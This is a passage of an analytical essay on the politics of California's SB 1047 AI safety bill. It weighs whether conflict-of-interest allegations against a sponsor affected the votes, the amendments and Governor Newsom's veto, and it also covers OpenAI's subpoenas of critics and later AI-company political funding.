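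The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit between OpenAI and Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and was challenging its plan to become a more conventional business. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that this brief and Encode's partly undisclosed funding raised "legitimate questions". He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest, and that subpoenas were a normal way to find out.

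Calvin denied any link to Musk. "He doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him," he said, as quoted by The Decoder. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. The company had subpoenaed all his private communications about SB 53 while the bill was still before the legislature. Encode refused to hand over any documents, saying that Musk did not fund it, and Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI had not responded since.

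Kwon was entitled to ask who funds a group that takes part in a lawsuit. Musk also had an indirect connection to Encode, because he had given money to the Future of Life Institute, which had given money to Encode. That doesn't contradict Calvin's denial, since a past donor to a foundation does not normally choose its later grants, and OpenAI offered no public evidence that Musk had chosen this one.

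The breadth of the request is harder to defend. Messages about the wording of SB 53 would reveal much more about Encode's lobbying strategy than about its donors, and OpenAI had its own interest in the bill. It had written to Newsom proposing that companies count as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements. Calvin said this could have exempted OpenAI from important parts of the law. Kwon said the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered "comments for harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

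OpenAI also subpoenaed other critics. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas. One was the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity that had criticised OpenAI over its charitable assets, which suggests that the company's inquiries extended well beyond the groups that had campaigned for AI safety laws.

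Another was the Midas Project, a small watchdog group. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, wrote on X that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have been happy to answer "man I wish". He said OpenAI had instead asked for what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. Johnston later said that insurance brokers had refused to cover the group because of news about the case, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*.

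Some staff at OpenAI were uneasy. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and urged the company not to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

### Company money in 2026

Anthropic has since begun funding political campaigning on a scale no one alleged during the fight over SB 1047. Early in 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates for AI safety and transparency and has ties to three political action committees. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was the group's only disclosed donor.

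The claim that an AI company is funding the campaign for AI regulation is therefore much easier to support in 2026 than it was in 2024, but it can't be applied to the campaign for SB 1047. Public First Action did not sponsor that bill, and Anthropic spent the summer of 2024 asking Wiener to weaken it.

The newer group raises the question of disclosure again. By the end of June it said it had raised $80 million, partly because of a backlash against spending by political committees that favor the AI industry. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said Anthropic had not added to its earlier donation. If so, three-quarters of the money came from other donors, whom federal election law does not require the group to name. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*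 criticized this secrecy because the group lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had given $500,000 to one of the committees, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

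## How much did the allegations cost the campaign?

The accusation about Gray Swan led Hendrycks to give up his shares, but there is little sign that it did the campaign much harm. Pirate Wires published Gorrell's article 72 days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so there was time for the accusation to affect the campaign. The clearest evidence of harm would be a legislator changing a vote because of the accusation. Other evidence would include a supporter withdrawing over it, a letter or official statement citing it, or a participant later saying that it had mattered.

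### The votes

The bill faced more opposition in August than in the spring. LegiScan's *Votes* lists the three vote counts from before the accusation, and FastDemocracy lists the three from after it.

| Date (2024) | Body | Ayes | Noes | Ayes as share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Senate | 32 | 1 | 97% |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 July | Assembly judiciary committee | 9 | 1 | 90% |
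| 15 August | Assembly appropriations committee | 11 | 3 | 79% |
| 28 August | Assembly | 48 | 16 | 75% |
| 29 August | Senate, on the amended bill | 30 | 9 | 77% |

Other accounts give different figures for the last two votes. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) and LAist's *California’s big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's* put the Assembly vote at 41–9, while Astral Codex Ten gives 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), settles the Assembly count by naming the 48 members who voted for the bill and the 16 who voted against it.

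The 41–9 figure was probably an early tally, since members often add their votes after the clerk announces a result. Minutes before SB 1047 came up, the clerk announced a 55–0 vote for a tribal housing bill, according to the CalMatters transcript, but the official journal lists the vote as 77–0.

A California bill needs votes from a majority of all members, 41 of 80 in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. To stop SB 1047, opponents would have had to win over eight more Assembly members or ten more senators.

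The Assembly vote may have been tighter than this suggests. If the early tally was right, the bill had exactly the 41 votes it needed when the press first reported the result, and the members who voted later split seven to seven. Backing a controversial bill is safer once it has passed. Steve Bennett, the Assembly member who presented the bill for Wiener, told his colleagues he believed it was "a close bill".

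The Senate figures are the best evidence of changed votes, because the same 40-seat house voted before and after the accusation. The ayes fell by two, the noes rose by eight, and the number of senators not voting fell from seven to one. The simplest explanation is that six senators who had not voted in May, and two who had voted for the bill, voted no in August. More senators may have changed position if some moved in the other direction.

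Gray Swan could account for some of that change, but since May, OpenAI, Google and Meta had also come out against the bill, members of Congress had asked Newsom to veto it, and Wiener had accepted a long list of amendments. No senator or Assembly member appears to have said publicly that Hendrycks's shares changed their vote. Even if the shares explained all eight new no votes in the Senate, they did not stop the bill from passing.

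The charge could therefore have been decisive only in the governor's decision. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, and the bill was six short in the Assembly. Six more votes would probably not have led to an override, even if the charge was the reason the bill lacked them, because the legislature had not overridden any governor's veto for more than four decades.

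### Supporters and the floor debate

None of the three sponsors withdrew after the accusation, and no prominent supporter appears to have dropped out because of it. The bill also gained some important support. Musk endorsed it, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in its favor, and Anthropic told Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

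Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, also continued to support the bill. "We cannot let corporations grade their own homework," he said, as quoted by IAPP. He was arguing for outside checks, the part of the bill that Gorrell had attacked.

Other potential supporters might still have read about Gray Swan and stayed quiet, and nobody else would know. But Musk and Anthropic had far more reason than most to follow the controversy, and it did not deter them.

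None of the 16 members who voted against the bill used the Assembly's final debate to raise the charge. The debate lasted 15 minutes, and all five members who spoke supported the bill, according to the CalMatters transcript. In closing, Bennett went through seven objections: that the bill would stifle innovation, favor big tech companies, impose unreasonable liability, use vague terms, effectively ban open-source models, regulate models instead of their applications, and do a job that belonged to the federal government. He did not list a conflict of interest, though a supporter might not want to bring up an embarrassing charge.

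Neither of the two speakers who said they did not know much about AI mentioned relying on Hendrycks, one of the bill's main experts. Legislators like these have to rely on experts, so the charge against him might have worried them. Jim Wood, who admitted to knowing "very little", based his argument on how slowly Congress had acted on medical bills and drug prices. Al Muratsuchi, who did not claim to understand AI fully, said he had taken notice when one of the "godfathers of AI" called the technology a possible threat to humanity.

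Muratsuchi had also met one of the sponsors, though he did not say which one or when. He told the Assembly that his main concern at the meeting was whether the bill would drive AI developers out of California.

### What opponents wrote

The bill's most influential opponents mostly objected to its effect on innovation. Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill's thresholds were arbitrary and would burden startups. In mid-August, eight California Democrats in Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They argued that it focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected harms AI was already causing, that the science of safety testing was immature, and that developers might stop releasing open models.

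Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who represented San Francisco, then issued a statement calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Neither the congressional letter nor Pelosi's statement mentioned Gray Swan, and her description of the bill as "well-intentioned" suggests she did not think a sponsor had designed it for profit.

Trade groups made similar arguments after the bill passed. In Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, Todd O'Boyle, the technology lobby's senior policy director, said that legislators were passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies" and should concentrate on "real-life bad actors and harms". His group and seven other organisations asked Newsom to veto the bill.

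Opponents may have dropped the charge partly because Hendrycks had given up his stake in July. By August, an opponent who raised it would have had to explain why shares he was giving up still mattered. The charge's absence from these letters therefore doesn't show that the stake would have been harmless if he had kept it. If he had still owned part of Gray Swan when the bill reached Newsom, opponents could easily have argued that he would profit from the audit clause. He may have protected the campaign by giving up the shares before most of the lobbying of the governor began.

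The financial interests of Fei-Fei Li, an expert who criticized the bill, received even less attention. An article quoted in Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the congressional letter and Pelosi's statement both relied prominently on Li's criticism, but neither mentioned her startup. Pelosi presented Li as one of the world's top thinkers on AI. In these documents, the politicians who asked for a veto also did not use the conflict charge against Hendrycks, whose interest was comparable to Li's.

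### The August amendments

Wiener's amendments of 15 August weakened the bill considerably, but they do not appear to be a response to Gorrell. *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (Waters, 2024) reported that the bill cleared the Assembly's appropriations committee with these changes. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* attributed them to suggestions from Anthropic. Consumer Watchdog is an advocacy group that disliked the changes, but its account agrees with Calvin's.

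The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury, and also changed the standard developers had to meet. The bill had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and critics complained that no developer could give such an assurance. The new standard was "reasonable care", which courts already use in negligence cases. It requires a developer to take sensible precautions, but not to give assurances about the result.

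If legislators had been worried about Gray Swan, they could have dropped the outside audits, barred companies with ties to the sponsors from doing them, or required the sponsors to disclose their directors' investments. They did none of these things, and they moved up the start date for mandatory audits by two years.

The new rules for auditors come closest to a response to the allegations, and a legislator who had read Gorrell might well have welcomed them. But they did not address his complaint, and such rules are a normal part of any law on audits.

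Anthropic's requests are a simpler and better documented explanation for the removal of the Frontier Model Division than a concession to Gorrell, who had mistakenly claimed that the division would pick the auditors. Technology companies also had their own reasons to oppose a new regulator.

### The veto

Newsom's veto message did not mention Gray Swan, Hendrycks, the sponsors or their funders. His main objection was that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which he wrote "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

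This silence is only weak evidence, because a governor would rarely discuss an advocate's investments in a veto message even if they had bothered him. Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent estimate that the charge influenced Newsom, and thinks he would have mentioned it only 20 percent of the time if it had. After reading a message that leaves it out, that person should still estimate about 8 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but the omission changes the estimate so little that the governor's earlier statements are more useful evidence.

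Newsom had doubts about the bill before Gray Swan launched. When reporters asked him about it in May, he avoided taking a side and said lawmakers had to balance calls for regulation against the danger of overdoing it, KQED reported. At a Salesforce conference on 17 September, he said he was worried about a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. His public concerns were much the same in September as in May, which suggests the accusation had little influence on them.

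#### Was the stated reason sincere?

Many of the bill's supporters did not believe Newsom's explanation. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that nobody wanted to reject SB 1047 for failing to cover smaller models, since its opponents had complained that it covered too much. He also thought Newsom had no plan for a stricter bill. One of his sources offered a more generous reading, that Newsom wanted to regulate the uses of AI instead of the models.

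On the generous reading, the objection had plenty of support. Andrew Ng had asked in July for rules on particular uses, and Bennett had replied to the same argument on the Assembly floor a month before the veto. Alexander's complaint is stronger against the literal claim about small models, but he also had a good answer to the generous reading. He argued that if a terrorist group adapted a powerful model to make a weapon, a law that regulated only the model's use would work only if the terrorists obeyed it.

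#### Donors and party figures

Alexander's own explanation in Astral Codex Ten is that wealthy opponents had more influence with the governor. He emphasised Ron Conway, a technology investor and longtime ally of Newsom. Conway gave $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall in 2021 and helped organise the technology industry behind him. Alexander wrote that Conway "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047, and that something similar was probably true of the investor Reid Hoffman and of Garry Tan at Y Combinator.

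This account is plausible, but it rests on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, who had just lost and had a motive to blame money for their defeat. It shows that Conway was in a position to influence Newsom, but not what Conway told him or whether it worked. Alexander admitted that he did not fully understand why Conway opposed the bill.

Newsom may also have listened to senior Democrats. Ghaffary (2024) noted in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* that national figures had both praised and criticised the bill, which is unusual attention for a state law. A governor with ambitions beyond California had reason to care what Pelosi and other members of Congress thought. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave a "boring" explanation for Pelosi's statement, which was that she represented San Francisco and had many friends and donors in technology. He also passed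 on a theory, which he called conspiratorial, that she wanted to deny Wiener a victory because he was her daughter's rival for Pelosi's seat in Congress. He gave no evidence that this motive affected her statement.

#### Li and the fear for open models

Li's influence is easier to document. Her article gave politicians a respected expert to cite, and Newsom announced on the day of the veto that she would help advise the state on AI. This shows that he trusted her, and her warning about open-source software matches the concern he had expressed at the Salesforce conference. But it doesn't prove that she persuaded him to veto the bill, since he may have chosen her because she already agreed with him.

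These explanations can all be partly true. A governor who was already worried about startups and open models would find it easier to veto a bill that his donors disliked, and Li and Pelosi gave him respectable support for doing so. Each explanation is supported by some evidence, such as a public statement, a political relationship or an appointment, while the only evidence that the Gray Swan charge influenced the veto is that it came first.

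Newsom might still have heard the charge privately. Pirate Wires is popular with people in technology, and an investor could have mentioned the story to him as a reason to distrust the bill. But the people likely to tell him already opposed SB 1047. Tan made his remark about effective altruism before Gray Swan launched, so his dislike of the campaign did not depend on Hendrycks's shares.

### The polls

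Polls on SB 1047 gave very different results depending on who paid for them and how the question was worded. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against. It told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency and could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following the orders of state bureaucrats. This wording probably lowered support, and it was misleading because few small startups would have come near the bill's cost thresholds.

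The Center for AI Safety had also paid for a poll, in which 77 percent of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. That wording favors the bill instead, because it mentions a benefit but not the cost.

The fairest poll was probably the one that supporters and opponents worded together. According to Astral Codex Ten, it found 62 percent in favor of the bill and 25 percent against, with strong support among Democrats, Republicans and technology workers.

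Polls by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, also allow a rough comparison of support before and after the accusation. They found 59 percent support and 20 percent opposition on 9 July, and 70 percent support and 13 percent opposition in late August. Differences in wording or sampling could account for some of the rise, but the polls show no fall in support.

The polls provide little evidence about the effect of the Gray Swan allegations, because most voters had probably never heard of the company. They mainly weaken the idea that Newsom vetoed the bill because the public had turned against it. Opinions about Hendrycks could have mattered only among a few hundred legislators, officials, donors and journalists, whose views no statewide poll could measure.

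### Costs outside the vote count

The most obvious cost fell on Hendrycks, who gave up his stake in Gray Swan and has missed any gain in its value since. This did not take money from the Action Fund.

The campaign also lost some time. Hendrycks had to answer critics on X and decide what to do about his shares, while Calvin dealt with Pirate Wires. Nobody has published how many hours this took, but the Action Fund's accounts provide an upper estimate for the busiest period, from 17 July, when Hendrycks first replied, to 25 July, when Gray Swan announced the divestment. The Action Fund spent about $2.4 million in 2024, or roughly $6,500 a day. If the whole organisation had done nothing else for those nine days, the cost would have been about $59,000, or 2.5 percent of the year's spending. The true figure was probably much lower.

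Money is a poor measure of a few key people's time, though. Those nine days fell in the legislature's summer recess, when the sponsors were preparing for the final votes and negotiating amendments. Defending himself left Hendrycks less time to explain the bill.

The damage to the sponsors' standing is harder to estimate. Gorrell gave people who already distrusted AI safety groups a specific example to cite, and some accounts after the veto repeated it with errors that made it sound worse.

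The campaign seems to have improved the movement's standing with some people on the left. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that socialists used to accuse people worried about AI catastrophes of being stooges for technology companies. During the fight over SB 1047, he was surprised by how fairly socialist magazines covered it, and one of them, Jacobin, described the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity". He thought opposing some of Silicon Valley's billionaires might have made the movement more acceptable as an ally. This is one sympathetic writer's impression, but it suggests that these readers were more struck by the money behind the opposition than by Hendrycks's shares.

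### SB 53 and later accounts

SB 1047's other two sponsors also sponsored SB 53, Wiener's 2025 bill, but the CAIS Action Fund did not. This is the strongest circumstantial sign that the allegations did lasting damage, because Wiener might have wanted to avoid another argument about Hendrycks.

But there are other explanations. Calvin had moved from the Action Fund to Encode, so the team still had much of the relevant experience. The Action Fund also worked on federal policy and may have preferred to concentrate on that. Wiener could have decided that he needed only one group with technical expertise, whatever he thought of Hendrycks. Neither Wiener nor the Action Fund appears to have said publicly why the Action Fund did not sponsor the bill, and the other sponsors are not known to have blamed the accusation.

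SB 53 became law in September 2025, but this does not show that removing the Action Fund helped. The bill was much milder than SB 1047, followed recommendations from Newsom's own working group, and no longer required audits by the final vote. Any of these differences could have made it easier for Newsom to sign.

Accounts written after the veto rarely cite the Gray Swan charge as a reason for the bill's defeat. Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of massive corporations, and complained that it left the most powerful AI companies without binding rules.

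Alexander gives the most detailed account from the supporters' side. He mentioned the charge in Astral Codex Ten, but he explained the bill's failure in terms of donors, favors and political experience. He wrote that the opponents had spent decades building political influence, while his own side had barely existed that long. He admired Hendrycks, so he may have been slow to see the shares as a mistake. But a supporter looking for someone to blame could easily have pointed to an unfair smear, and Alexander did not say that the allegations had helped defeat the bill.

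Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill, had no reason to protect its sponsors. After the veto, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces and named audits of frontier models as one worth considering. He probably would not have suggested this if he had thought the audit clause was a scheme to enrich Hendrycks. Ball was more worried that AI safety groups would join forces with unions and other critics of technology. He pointed out that Encode Justice had already recruited more than 100 actors to the campaign, some of whom dismissed the risk of catastrophe and simply disliked AI.

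Suspicion about the sponsors' money continued after the veto, as OpenAI's subpoenas showed in 2025, but by then the questions were about Musk and undisclosed donors. Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan had mostly stopped coming up.
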